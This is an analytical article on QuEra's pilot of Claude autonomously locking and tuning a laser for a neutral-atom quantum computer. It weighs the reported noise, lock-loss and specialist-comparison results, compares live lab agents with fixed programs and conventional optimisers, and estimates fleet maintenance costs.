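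A laser with a narrow linewidth can therefore still be bad for gates. The University of Hamburg is preparing a laser for a neutral-atom computer based on ytterbium. Its linewidth is about 3 kHz, but its spectrum also shows clear servo bumps about 500 kHz from the carrier, which the linewidth doesn't reflect. The group expects to drive its atoms at Rabi frequencies on the order of a megahertz, close enough for the bumps to affect the gates.

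### Why the settings are hard to find by hand

Feedback with a gain of G reduces the laser's noise to 1/(1 + G) of its original size, so a gain of 9 leaves a tenth of it. Near a servo bump, where the correction comes too late, G is in effect negative. If G is −0.8 there, 1/(1 + G) is 5, so the feedback makes the noise five times larger. Delay also limits how fast a loop can usefully respond, and Yan and colleagues put the limit at a few megahertz for high-performance systems.

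Turning the gain down at the bad speeds doesn't fully solve the problem. If r(f) is the noise with feedback divided by the noise without it, then for any practical loop of this kind

∫ ln r(f) df ≥ 0.

The logarithm is negative where the feedback suppresses noise and positive where it amplifies noise, so suppressing noise at some speeds always means amplifying it at others. Suppose a loop cuts the noise tenfold at every speed up to 100 kHz. If it spreads the amplification evenly over the next 400 kHz, it multiplies the noise there by about 1.8. If it confines the amplification to the next 100 kHz, it multiplies the noise there by ten, which is a large servo bump. Much of tuning is deciding where the amplification will do the least harm.

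A common way to tune a lock at the bench is to raise one gain until the lock starts to oscillate, then lower it slightly. This works well for a single loop. But QuEra's laser has several loops acting on it at once, and noze describes its twelve feedback parameters as interdependent, so the best value of each depends on the others.

An invented example with two gains, x and y, shows the difficulty. Suppose the noise is

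N = (x + y − 10)² + (x − y)²/10.

The first term is smallest when the gains add up to 10, and the second, weaker term is smallest when they are equal. At x = 10 and y = 0, the noise is 10. Adjusting x alone lowers the noise only to about 9.1, where x seems optimal, but moving both gains to 5 would bring it to zero. Adjusting one knob at a time eventually gets there in many small steps, but with twelve knobs there are 66 pairs that could interact like this.

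Trying every combination is also impractical. Ten possible values for each parameter give a trillion combinations, which would take about 160,000 years to test at five seconds each. A specialist's tuning session at QuEra lasted up to half an hour, so the specialist relied on experience and stopped when the lock seemed good enough.

### How Claude searched

According to QuEra, Claude began by mapping which of the twelve parameters mattered. A simple way to do this is to raise and lower each one slightly and measure the noise after each change, which takes 24 measurements. This can make the later search much smaller. If only four parameters had a strong effect, trying ten values of each would mean 10,000 combinations, which a machine can test in a day.

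Claude then changed the settings within a safe range that the engineers had fixed, and recomputed the full noise spectrum after each change. The spectrum shows both the total noise and any new peak at a frequency that matters for the gates. A single number for the total noise would have been quicker to compare, but it can improve while such a peak grows. Recording a spectrum takes very little time, because a hundredth of a second of data is enough to separate features 100 Hz apart. To reveal noise at 220 kHz, the electronics need to take more than 440,000 readings a second.

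Claude reverted any setting that dropped the lock, which is safe only if something can then restore the lock. At the old rate of 1.6 drops an hour, the lock would drop about 26 times in a 16-hour search even if every new setting were harmless, and the first drop would come after less than 40 minutes on average. An unattended search therefore needed automatic recovery, and QuEra was right to automate recovery first.

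The last step was an overnight run to confirm the chosen settings. This was needed because the best result in a long search usually looks a little better than it is, by chance. If 363 settings were all equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the best of them would appear about 15% quieter than it really was. A long run with fixed settings removes this bias and also catches settings that are quiet for a few seconds but fail when the room warms up.

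QuEra reports that none of the roughly 12,500 evaluations in the tuning work caused a mode hop. The laser hopped 43 times on its own during the pilot, so QuEra presumably means that no new setting provoked a hop. By the rule of three used for the recovery trials, the chance that an evaluation causes a hop is probably below one in 4,000. The evaluations were not independent, since many must have used nearly the same settings, but the result does suggest that the engineers chose the safe range well.

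noze gives a much smaller count, 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, or one every two minutes and 40 seconds. Neither QuEra nor noze explains how the two numbers relate. National Taiwan University's *QuEra Uses AI to Autonomously Lock and Tune Quantum-Computer Lasers* (2026) describes the 12,500 as combinations of the twelve parameters. If both counts cover the same run, each experiment contained about 34 evaluations of under five seconds each. This would fit the way agents work through MHS, where Claude can plan an experiment and leave a script to step through the settings. The counts could equally come from different runs.

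### What improved

The published results mix several measures and two different starting points:

| Measure | Before | After | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error remaining in the feedback loop | 15.7 mV, with a specialist's existing settings | 1.55 mV | The feedback's own sensor |
| Residual frequency noise | Five times the later level | One fifth | Probably the same sensor |
| Lost locks | 1.6 an hour | None in about 19 hours | A count during unattended running |
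| A figure related to linewidth | 58 kHz, with a specialist's fresh settings | 21 kHz | An independent instrument |

The tenfold fall in millivolts and the fivefold fall in frequency noise may both be correct. Converting a voltage to a frequency error depends on the slope of the error signal, which can change between measurements, and the two figures may also cover fluctuations of different speeds. Even so, the tenfold figure is not a general measure of how much the laser improved.

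The fall in lost locks is easier to interpret. At the old rate of 1.6 drops an hour, the laser should have lost its lock about 30 times in 19 hours. If drops occur independently, the chance of seeing none in that time is e⁻³⁰·⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. Luck can't explain that, so something about the lock had changed.

The size of the improvement is less certain. With no drops in 19 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3/19 an hour at 95% confidence, or about one drop every six hours. The test therefore supports at least a tenfold improvement, and the true one could be far larger. To show that the laser loses its lock less than once a week, QuEra would need about three weeks (500 hours) without a drop.

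Even a low rate of drops could matter for long calculations. National Taiwan University points out that future machines may have to run a program for hours or days, and that a brief hardware failure could ruin the result. If the laser lost its lock 0.16 times an hour, only about one ten-hour calculation in five would finish without a drop, compared with fewer than one in eight million at the old rate. The 19-hour run included at most one working day, so it may have missed weekly disturbances, such as a delivery or a test of the building's ventilation.

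The lock became both quieter and more robust, which is somewhat surprising because Scott found that low noise and robustness usually conflict. That conflict applies to a loop that is already close to its best, so Claude could improve both at once if the old settings were far from it. Lower noise can also prevent drops directly. If the error signal's useful range extends to five times the typical frequency error, random jitter will occasionally push the laser outside it. After a fivefold cut in the noise, the range extends to 25 times the typical error, and only a real disturbance can push the laser that far.

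### Why the feedback's own reading can flatter a setting

The 1.55 mV is an *in-loop measurement*, a reading from the same sensor that the feedback uses. The feedback makes this reading small, but the sensor has its own noise, so a small reading doesn't necessarily mean the laser is equally quiet.

Let N be the laser's noise without feedback and n the noise of the sensor, both expressed as frequency errors. With a gain of G, the sensor reads

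(N + n)/(1 + G),

while the laser's actual error is

(N − Gn)/(1 + G).

As the gain rises, the reading approaches zero, but the actual error approaches −n because the feedback corrects for sensor noise as if it were laser error, which copies the noise onto the light.

Suppose N is typically 100 kHz and n is 5 kHz. With a gain of 9, the sensor reads 10.0 kHz and the laser's true error is 11.0 kHz, so the reading is fairly accurate. Raising the gain to 99 cuts the reading tenfold, to 1.0 kHz, but cuts the true error only about twofold, to 5.1 kHz.

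A reading can also fall when the laser hasn't changed. If one of the adjustable parameters set the amplification of the error signal, halving it would halve the reading in millivolts. An agent that searches hundreds of settings for the lowest reading is quite likely to find any setting that has this effect, and it may not recognise that the laser is no better. A specialist can make the same mistake, but has fewer chances to when trying a dozen settings in half an hour.

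An *out-of-loop measurement* avoids these problems by using an instrument outside the feedback loop. The instrument has noise too, but that noise doesn't enter the loop, so the feedback can't cancel it. The instrument only has to be quieter than the laser it measures.

### The comparison with a specialist

noze reports that, for the independent test, a specialist retuned the same laser from scratch, using their own method and without seeing Claude's result. The team then measured both sets of parameters with a phase noise analyser, which records how much the phase of the light fluctuates at each frequency. Claude could not influence this instrument and had not used its measurements to tune the laser.

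The specialist's settings and Claude's performed equally across most of the band. The exception was a resonance near 220 kHz, a frequency at which the system tended to ring. Claude's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold, while the specialist's had left it in place. A measure related to linewidth was 58 kHz with the specialist's settings and 21 kHz with Claude's.

A peak like this is easy to overlook at the bench because it doesn't break the lock and looks like a slightly thicker line on an oscilloscope set to show slow drift. Claude recomputed the spectrum after every change, which gave it a much better chance of noticing the peak. A specialist looking at the same spectrum would probably have noticed it too, so the advantage may come as much from the measurement as from the AI.

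The resonance alone could account for the difference between 58 and 21 kHz. If the figure is a total of the σ kind, separate sources of noise add as squares, and the resonance contributed about

√(58² − 21²) ≈ 54 kHz.

A wobble of 54 kHz repeating at 220 kHz shifts the phase of the light by 54/220, or about 0.25 radians, and moves about 6% of the laser's power into sidebands. If the thousandfold suppression refers to noise power, as it usually does on a spectrum, the wobble became about 32 times smaller and the power in those sidebands fell to less than 0.01% of the total. These numbers depend on how QuEra defined the figure, and a different definition could easily make the sidebands several times weaker.

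A total that includes fast noise can be many times the width of the laser's peak, as in the example with S₀ = 1,000 Hz²/Hz. So the 21 kHz also doesn't mean that the laser misses QuEra's illustrative limit of ±1 kHz by a factor of 21.

How much the correction helps a gate depends on how fast the laser drives the atoms. Noise does the most harm at the Rabi frequency, so a gate driven at 1 MHz would gain much less than one driven at about 220 kHz. The testbed experiment compared spectra, so the effect on QuEra's own atoms has yet to be measured.

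### Was the lock steadier than a specialist's?

In the summary at the top of its press release, QuEra says Claude held the laser "steadier than a specialist's manual tune". Further down, it says more carefully that Claude's settings "matched" the specialist's and corrected one flaw. The second description fits the measurements better.

The first claim is defensible if "steadier" means less total noise, since 21 kHz is well below 58 kHz. The fivefold cut in noise was relative to the settings already on the machine, but a reader who combines it with the "steadier" claim could easily conclude that Claude beat an expert by a factor of five. Most of the advantage disappeared against a fresh tune by a specialist, which suggests that anyone who retuned the laser carefully could have achieved much of the original improvement.

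noze gives no in-loop reading for the fresh manual tune, and it would be useful to have one. If the specialist's new settings also read about 1.6 mV, the old ones had simply gone stale. If they read closer to 15 mV while the analyser showed nearly equal noise, the in-loop reading was exaggerating Claude's improvement. The count of lost locks has the same gap. The old settings dropped the lock 1.6 times an hour, but that doesn't tell us how long a fresh manual tune would have held.

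It was also a single comparison with one specialist on one laser. Another expert might have found the resonance, or left a worse one. If the specialist spent the usual half hour, Claude's 16 hours were 32 times as long. An agent that matches an expert overnight, without taking any of the expert's time, is still valuable to a company with more lasers than specialists, but this result isn't evidence that the agent is better at tuning lasers.

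### A second wavelength in one night

A Ti:sapphire laser can work at many wavelengths, but each one needs its own feedback settings. Finding them normally takes QuEra weeks of hands-on work. Claude found a set from scratch in one night, unattended, and the laser ended up about ten times quieter.

The old settings could not be reused unchanged because the loop's overall gain depends on the optics as well as the electronics. If the cavity's mirrors reflect slightly less at the new wavelength and its resonance is twice as wide, the same small frequency error produces half the voltage, so the electronic gain has to double to give the same correction. The laser's power and the detector's sensitivity also change with wavelength, and both affect the voltage.

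QuEra credits the speed of the second campaign to safety practices and measurements carried over from the first, which took weeks. The engineers had already worked out a safe range and a way to judge a lock, so Claude could spend the night searching. Some of the physics probably carried over too. Cable delays and mechanical resonances in the piezo stay much the same when the colour of the light changes, so the parameters that matter at one wavelength are a good first guess for those that matter at another.

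The experiments noze describes may be this second run. They took 16 unattended hours and reduced the noise tenfold, which is closer to QuEra's description of the second wavelength than to the fivefold improvement of the first campaign. This would also explain why the two counts differ, since most of the 12,500 evaluations would belong to the first campaign and the second would have needed only 363 experiments. But noze doesn't mention a change of wavelength, and says a specialist had already tuned the laser to 15.7 mV, which is an odd starting point for a search from scratch.

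The tenfold improvement is relative to the starting settings, so if those were rough, the result could still be worse than a good manual tune. The independent comparison with a specialist is much stronger evidence, and it would be worth repeating at the second wavelength.

The time saving is more convincing, although much of it comes from using the laser at night. At the rate of noze's 363 experiments, a specialist could run about 11 in a half-hour session, so the whole set would take 32 sessions, or just over three working weeks at two sessions a day. An agent no faster than the specialist at each experiment could still finish in one night, provided nothing stopped it while the building was empty.

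## Whether the AI should stay in the loop

At the end of QuEra's pilot, the laser's recovery program ran without Claude, but tuning the same laser still required Claude each time. QuEra says that packaging the tuning as a standalone tool is next on its engineering list, so this dependence on Claude is probably temporary.

Anyone who automates such hardware has to choose whether the agent writes a fixed program and leaves, or stays and operates the equipment whenever the job comes up. noze finds the first arrangement in every published MHS pilot and considers it the most solid part of them, because the laboratory pays for the reasoning once and keeps a program that people can read. Including every pilot slightly overstates the pattern, since Carnegie Mellon's agent, for example, was still making decisions in the middle of its experiment.

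### What changes when the agent stays

The fixed program is faster than a live agent would be, but only moderately. If an agent needed eight decisions to recover the laser and took three seconds over each, it would add 24 seconds to the 10 to 14 seconds that QuEra's program needs for the hardest faults. The laser would still be working again in under a minute, far sooner than with an expert. Only the quick retreat after the coarse sweep would need a script.

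Running costs matter even less. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran agents on a quantum chip for three hours and paid less than $5 for the language model, or under 3 cents a minute. At that rate, an agent that spent a minute on each lost lock would cost less than $400 a year, even if the laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. An agent that watched the laser around the clock would cost up to $14,600 a year. Stronger models can cost several times as much, but the testbed's hardware is worth $0.7 million.

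Predictability is a much better reason to prefer a fixed program. In a benchmark of 80 instructions, Cao and colleagues' best model, GPT-4o, translated 97% correctly into commands for the laboratory. If an agent made eight decisions in a row at that rate, the chance of getting all of them right would be

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78.

GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. But to match the recovery program's 99.3% over eight decisions without retries, an agent would have to get each decision right 99.9% of the time.

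Test results also stay valid for longer with a fixed program, because the code that passed QuEra's 700 trials will be the same next month. A live agent may react differently to identical readings, and if its supplier replaces the model, the laboratory has to repeat the tests. Engineers can also read a fixed program before it runs. A live agent decides what to do only when a fault occurs, so people have to review its decisions one at a time or read the log afterwards.

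The main advantage of a live agent is that it can respond to faults nobody foresaw. When one occurs, QuEra's program can only work through its existing branches and then call an engineer. An agent could study the readings and try something new, though whether that would work depends on the fault. A condition of the rig caused all five of the program's misses, and Claude was poor at diagnosing hardware, so it might not have succeeded in any of those cases.

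### Agents that calibrate superconducting chips

Most of the evidence on live agents comes from superconducting qubits, which are circuits on a chip cooled to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Once the chip is cold, researchers control it almost entirely through software, so an agent misses little that a person could see or touch. Cao and colleagues add that an agent is very unlikely to damage such a chip and can try again after a failure. On a laser table, an agent's mistakes are more likely to cause damage or be hard to undo.

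*Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol calibrated a six-qubit chip at MIT that nobody had measured before. The agent used the group's existing measurement software. Researchers also gave it *skills*, written guides to each measurement that list common causes of failure and show examples of good and bad plots. They needed several months to work out what information the agent required, so keeping an agent in the loop also takes development time.

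Each qubit on the chip has a resonator, a second circuit whose frequency reveals the qubit's state. The agent found all six resonators, although their signals were small compared with background fluctuations. It then made 40 standard measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits, and the researchers intervened to improve only four of the results.

The other two qubits are tunable, meaning a magnetic field changes their frequency. On one of them, the signal was faint over much of the range, and the agent made two mistakes. First it gave up, concluding that the signal was too weak to fit. A researcher told it to scan a wider range and suggested better settings. Its second mistake was to accept a scan that was still inadequate. The researcher pointed out that the signal had probably moved outside the scanned window, and the agent then found the missing parts and traced the whole curve.

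Giving up too early wastes time, but accepting a bad result is more serious. On QuEra's laser, that would mean reporting a lock on the wrong mode as a success. QuEra's program avoids this with a fixed test that doesn't depend on an agent's assessment of its own work.

Even the final scan contained an unknown feature near 4.8 gigahertz and an unexplained asymmetry, and someone with experience had to judge whether they mattered. This weakens the case for using a live agent on unforeseen faults, which often produce similarly ambiguous data.

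The agent let the researcher do other work in the meantime, but it didn't save time overall. An experienced researcher can characterise a set of fixed-frequency qubits in about a day, and Yankelevich and colleagues say that agents generally take longer. More agents would not help much, because the measurements on a chip run one after another and can take several minutes each. The MIT group now routinely uses agents on its standard chips. For new kinds of experiment, Yankelevich gives the agents narrower goals and keeps more of the decisions, according to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants*.

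The MIT group also combined an agent with a fixed program. The agent calibrated the tunable qubit at one magnetic field and used the results to set up a conventional loop, which stepped through other fields overnight. The loop took 200 measurements in 12 hours and skipped any point that failed. The agent monitored it and then investigated some of the failed points itself. This division of work is sensible because most of the 200 measurements needed no judgement.

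K-agents, an Oxford-led system by Cao and colleagues, keeps the language model more closely involved. It turns laboratory documents into many small agents, each covering one experiment or procedure. An execution agent splits a long job into stages and writes a rule for moving between them. After each stage, inspection agents examine the plots, and the execution agent decides whether to continue, repeat the stage or go back. In one run, a measurement had recorded too few oscillations to give a reliable frequency, so the system repeated it over a longer time.

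Dividing the work into stages also limits the length of the model's input. Language models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and the execution agent doesn't need the whole history of the experiment to choose its next step.

Cao and colleagues tested k-agents on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit chip. The hardest task was to find a drive frequency and strength for a two-qubit gate. The agents had three hours and could run at most 100 experiments and try at most 20 frequencies. They found settings that worked. The system then used its calibrations to entangle all three qubits.

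Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their system reacts more slowly than ordinary automation. They suggest storing the model's answers and reusing them when the same input recurs. If a laboratory did this for every common situation, the live agent would gradually become a fixed program. Another weakness is that a person could interrupt the agents only by stopping the entire run. That is acceptable on a chip, but on a laser it could leave a filter halfway through a movement.

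*Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL, the Heuristic Autonomous Lab, a system built at the University of Chicago that writes a new program for each step. HAL uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One part decides what to do next, and another writes the Python code. The code returns a short message, such as "Found 4 resonators", so the model doesn't have to interpret long lists of numbers.

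In the first test, the researchers asked HAL to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that contained only four. HAL reported four. A researcher told it to widen the range, and it then found and measured all eight. The job took five cycles and about five minutes. Because the researcher intervened straight away, the test doesn't show whether HAL would have widened the range unprompted.

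In the second test, a chatbot extracted an experimental method from a journal article, and HAL adapted it to the laboratory's own instruments. Once the instructions were ready, HAL took about three minutes to run the experiment, which measures how often reading a qubit knocks it out of the two levels that store its information. The measured rate was 12.4% per reading, with an uncertainty of 1.7 percentage points.

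HAL's code remains available after each run, so people can read, change and reuse it without the model. Li and colleagues, for example, combined several of HAL's programs themselves to study how the strength of the readout signal affects readout accuracy.

They also had HAL write the data-collection code separately from the analysis code. HAL writes the collection code without information about what the analysis will look for, so any data HAL invented would probably fail the analysis. The same precaution would suit QuEra's laser, where Claude both wrote the recovery program and ran the development tests. HAL's main limitation is that it depends on written knowledge supplied by the laboratory. That knowledge takes effort to collect, and depending on it keeps the system from going beyond what people already know.

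### Agents that work with ions and atoms

Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers need lasers, so mistakes can be more expensive than on a superconducting chip. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a system from the Duke Quantum Center and the National Quantum Laboratory that checks an agent's code before it reaches a trapped-ion experiment. Either a person approves the action, or a simulation of the hardware runs the code first and compares every operation with preset limits. People don't have to read each new program if the limits and the simulation are right.

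The researchers tried more than 1,900 scripts on the safety filter, many of them written to get past it. The filter approved every legitimate calibration script in the control set, but the researchers found some gaps that still need work.

Within these limits, the agent wrote its own routines for cooling the ions and driving the qubit. With guidance from an operator, it also built a system that cancels magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which extended the time the qubit kept its quantum state from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds. The agent rarely failed for lack of knowledge and mostly needed people to recognise when a problem called for a different approach, much as the MIT agent had to be told to look outside its scan window.

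The closest comparison with QuEra comes from Beijing. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked on a rubidium machine for 90 days. The log contains 877 tasks, about ten a day. The agent chooses a written procedure, starts a fixed measurement program and analyses the result. It then decides whether to accept the result, repeat the measurement or stop and ask a person. Conventional software outside the model enforces the limits.

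To align a Rydberg laser, for example, the agent measures how much the light shifts the atoms' energy levels at different places in the array. It moves a motorised mirror by a limited step, checks that the mirror has moved, and measures again until the beam is centred. Measuring the atoms tests the adjustment more directly than the laser instruments in QuEra's pilot could.

These 90 days show that a live agent can take part in routine maintenance for months, but Guo and colleagues made no controlled comparison with conventional operation, so the study doesn't show whether the agent does the job better or with less human effort. An experimenter also gave the instructions that started the work. The agent's procedures include reading the laser wavelengths but not restoring a lost laser lock, so QuEra can't learn from this study how well a live agent would restore one.

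### Could a conventional optimiser have tuned the laser?

QuEra's tuning was a search through twelve settings for a quieter laser. Physicists automated such searches long before language models existed. *Stochastic optimization of a cold atom experiment using a genetic algorithm* (Rohringer and Bücker, 2008) describes a program that tuned several stages of an experiment without human help. A genetic algorithm tries several combinations of settings, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to make the next group. The program outperformed a manual search, especially when there were many settings or the settings affected one another, as QuEra's do.

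A more economical method, now in wide use, is *Bayesian optimisation*. The program builds a statistical model from the settings it has already tried. For each untried setting x, the model predicts the noise N(x) and how uncertain that prediction is. The program usually tries the setting with the largest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, b − N(x))],

where b is the lowest noise found so far and E means the average over the model's uncertainty.

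Suppose the best result so far is 20 kHz, and the model predicts 19 ± 1 kHz for one setting and 22 ± 6 kHz for another. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve, the expected improvements are about 1.1 and 1.5 kHz. The program therefore tries the second setting, even though its prediction is worse, because it has a fair chance of being much better than expected. This helps the search avoid getting stuck near the first good setting it finds.

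Cold-atom researchers have used Bayesian optimisation on problems at least as large as QuEra's, usually to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they share a single quantum state. *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments* (2015) describes a program that reached a condensate in fewer experiments than a competing method. The program also worked out which settings mattered, as Claude did at the start of its tuning.

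*Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation* (2022) extended the method to as many as 55 interdependent settings. The program's sequence produced a rubidium condensate in 575 milliseconds, while the manually tuned sequence took three seconds, according to *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025). *Inspiration from machine learning on example of optimization of the Bose-Einstein condensate* (2023) reports that a group working with thulium atoms usually found its best result in 100 to 300 attempts when it adjusted 6 to 16 settings. Claude ran 363 experiments on twelve settings, slightly more than the thulium group usually needed. The problems are too different for a close comparison, but the numbers are not evidence that Claude searched unusually efficiently.

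Another option is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, so it can respond when conditions change. Physics World reported on a group that let such a program adjust 30 settings of its condensate apparatus.

Laser researchers have automated parts of their work too. *Linien* (2022) describes free software that improves the error signal used to lock a laser. The software searches only two settings, the frequency and strength of the modulation, and calculates the best value of a third. *Automating Experimental Optics with Sample Efficient Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes aligning a beam with a cavity using motors on two lenses and two mirrors. A camera identifies the pattern of light in the cavity so that the program can aim for the right one.

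Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid and robust laser-frequency auto-locking*, used Bayesian optimisation to find the right frequency for a diode laser. When the laser had drifted far from it, the search was five times faster than an ordinary scan. The program identifies the target by the spacing and relative size of the rubidium absorption lines, which vibration and temperature don't change. It was correct more than 99.5% of the time, even when the laser's intensity fluctuated by 50%. This method also protects against locking to the wrong line, and it needs no language model.

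None of these programs tuned twelve feedback parameters on a Ti:sapphire laser. Some of that job would not need an optimiser. *A practical guide to feedback control for Pound-Drever-Hall laser linewidth narrowing* (2024) gives the usual bench method as exact steps, such as halving each setting once the loop starts to oscillate. A short script could follow these steps, but it would have the same weakness as the bench method, which adjusts only one setting at a time.

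A conventional optimiser could very probably have done QuEra's search if someone had given it safe ranges, a way to restore a dropped lock and a good score to minimise. The score needs the most thought. In the 55-setting experiment, changing the score changed the balance between the number of atoms in the condensate and its purity. On a laser, a score based only on total noise could hide a peak that harms the gates, and an optimiser cannot detect that its score is flawed.

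An agent can help with this preparation, but it isn't clear how much of it Claude did at QuEra. Claude wrote the recovery code, and the engineers decided what would count as proof. QuEra says the automated procedure scored the whole noise spectrum, but doesn't say whether Claude or the engineers chose that score. It doesn't name Claude's search method either. Claude may have written a conventional optimiser and run it, which would have been a good solution.

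Cao and colleagues argue that agents are fundamentally different from Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, which usually need a lot of manual preparation and handle only narrow tasks. This is a good argument for using an agent to set up a search, but a weaker one for using it to choose every setting. Their gate search had only two settings, few enough for an ordinary optimiser. The language model was useful for the hard part, which was deciding from a plot whether each experiment had worked.

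QuEra could settle the question on its testbed by running Claude and a Bayesian optimiser from the same starting settings, with the same limits and score, for 363 experiments each. An independent instrument would then measure both results. Running each method on five nights would take less than two weeks and show whether any difference between them was larger than the variation from night to night. QuEra hasn't reported such a comparison.

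### Which jobs suit which arrangement

The case for a fixed program is strongest when the same fault keeps returning and instruments can confirm the repair, as in laser recovery. For simpler faults, people can write the program without an AI. *Long-term stable laser injection locking for quasi-CW applications* (2024) describes a small controller that keeps one laser locked to another. It sweeps the laser's current up and down, finds the point where the lock jumps, and returns to the best current. This takes about 0.4 seconds and can be done while the experiment isn't using the light.

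Conventional optimisers are the better-supported choice for finding the best values of a known set of parameters. They cost little to run, and cold-atom laboratories have relied on them for years. An agent may still save days of work by writing the code that connects the optimiser to the instruments.

A live agent makes more sense when the job changes each time, as it does with newly made chips. The MIT results support this for clear signals and for measurements that take minutes, where a few seconds of reasoning hardly matter. If the signals are faint or ambiguous, the evidence favours having an expert make the decisions, even if an agent collects the data.

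QuEra's tuning includes both kinds of job. Routine retuning at a familiar wavelength uses the same settings, limits and score each time, so it should suit the standalone tool QuEra plans. A new wavelength changes how the feedback responds, and the old ranges may no longer be safe or useful. Claude could help work out new ranges, which a laser specialist would approve before the search begins.

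## From the testbed to commercial machines

QuEra wants to sell quantum computers that run at customers' sites, and its main argument for the pilot is that these machines can't each have a laser expert nearby. Before the pilot, recovering from a severe fault took an expert 5 to 10 minutes, a tuning session took 15 to 30 minutes, and setting up a new wavelength took weeks. QuEra says that each generation of its machines has more lasers than the last. If the number of machines grows too, the company could have too few experts to serve all its customers.

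The computer in Japan already has this problem, because it is more than 10,000 kilometres from Boston and staff from QuEra's own lab can't come in to fix a laser lock that breaks at night. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Installs First Quantum Computer Outside Its Lab* (2025) quotes QuEra's president, Takuya Kitagawa, who called it the company's first on-premises deployment anywhere.

### Expert hours across a fleet

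Suppose QuEra supports 10 machines with 10 lasers each, and each laser has one severe lock loss a week. These numbers are invented, since QuEra hasn't said how many lasers its machines contain or how often they fail. At 7.5 minutes per recovery, the experts' work comes to

10 × 10 × 7.5 minutes = 750 minutes,

or about 12 hours a week. At a typical 6 seconds per recovery, Claude's program would need about 10 minutes of machine time for all 100 losses, or about 20 minutes if every one were a large mode hop. An expert would still have to deal with the program's failures, but at the testbed's rate there would be fewer than one a week.

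Twelve hours is about a third of one person's working week, which QuEra could easily afford, but having someone available at all times costs much more. If the losses occur evenly through the week, 76 of the 100 fall outside a 40-hour working week. With an hour's drive each way, those 76 would add 152 hours of travel, or nearly four full-time jobs. The machines would also be in different places, so each site would need its own expert on call to do about 75 minutes of recovery work a week.

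QuEra could avoid part of this cost without Claude's program. The program works entirely through software, so an expert could probably send the same commands from home over a secure connection. A few experts could then cover the whole fleet. But someone would still have to get up at 3 a.m., and the machine would stand idle until they did.

Tuning adds a similar amount of work. Retuning each of the 100 lasers once a month would take a specialist 25 to 50 hours a month. Commissioning is harder to estimate. If each of a machine's ten lasers needed two weeks of hands-on work, a new design would take 20 weeks. Later machines of that design could start from the same settings and would probably take much less time, so Claude's one-night commissioning would save the most time when QuEra changes a machine's design.

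The time saved also has to make up for the time spent developing the program. If four people worked on it for six weeks, that would be about 960 hours. A fleet that saves 12.5 hours a week would recover those hours in about a year and a half, while a single machine, which saves 1.25 hours a week, would take about 15 years. Avoided travel would shorten both periods, and recalibrating the program for each new laser would lengthen them. The financial case therefore depends heavily on how many machines QuEra sells.

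QuEra's claim that after the pilot "little or no expert guidance is required" is true, at most, of the jobs the pilot covered. In *Putting Quantum to Work*, which describes its on-premises machines, QuEra still offers operator training and promises to pass neutral-atom expertise on to the customer's team. Customers with their own machines will evidently need some of that expertise for now.

### What Aquila's uptime allows

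Aquila's uptime of more than 99% suggests that QuEra's cloud customers lose little time to severe laser faults, but this depends on which hours QuEra counts. QuEra's *Unlocking the Power of Quantum Computing as a Service* (2025) reports that Aquila was first available for 10 hours a week, then 50, and later as many as 130. If QuEra measures uptime against the 130 hours it offers, engineers can repair the machine during the other 38 hours of the week without lowering the figure.

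QuEra also builds some maintenance into the timetable. Its undated page *Aquila, Our 256-qubit quantum Computer* lists regular hours from Tuesday afternoon to Thursday evening, with four one-hour breaks for calibration. That leaves 48 hours of service, so the timetable probably dates from the 50-hour stage.

One per cent of 130 hours is 78 minutes, enough for ten expert recoveries of 7.5 minutes each, which is the rate in the fleet example, but that leaves almost no time for any other kind of fault. Aquila's severe laser faults are therefore probably rarer than one per laser per week, unless many happen outside its service hours. Perfect laser recovery could raise its uptime by less than one percentage point.

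Before Claude tuned it, the testbed's laser was much less reliable than this. It lost its lock 1.6 times an hour, which would add up to 208 times in 130 hours. If an expert had to spend 7.5 minutes fixing each loss, the machine would be down for 26 of those hours, for an uptime of 80%. Either Aquila's lasers hold their locks far better than the testbed's did, or QuEra's older automatic relocking already handles nearly all the losses.

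Aquila is in Boston, however, close to the people who can repair it. Suppose a similar machine elsewhere has two severe faults a week and a specialist needs 12 hours to reach it. The machine would be down for 24 hours a week, and its uptime, measured around the clock, would fall to 86%. With a program that recovers the laser in 12 seconds, the same faults would cause only 24 seconds of downtime a week. QuEra's argument is therefore much stronger for remote machines than for Aquila. Uptime figures from the computer in Japan would test it better, but QuEra does not appear to have published any.

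### Libra and longer computations

QuEra's next commercial machine, Libra, will demand more of its lasers. QuEra (2026) announced Libra in June as its first fault-tolerant computer, one that corrects its own errors as it calculates. Libra is due on Amazon Braket in 2028, with more than 256 logical qubits and about a million reliable operations per computation. According to QuEra's *Building the software stack for fault-tolerant neutral atom computers*, the logical qubits will need more than 10,000 physical ones, or about 40 each.

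AWS, Amazon's cloud business, expects the first uses to be in quantum chemistry, high-energy physics and materials simulation. It also warns that the first machines will have limited capacity, which makes each hour lost to a failed computation matter more.

Aquila rebuilds its array for every run, and a run takes a little over a tenth of a second. If a laser loses its lock, that run is spoiled and the machine sits idle until the lock is restored. A fault-tolerant machine has to keep its array running for much longer and replace the atoms that escape. Researchers at Harvard and MIT have kept an array of more than 3,000 atoms running for over two hours by loading fresh atoms into it. In a fault-tolerant machine, loading, moving, measuring and correcting happen at the same time, so the lasers for each must all stay locked at once.

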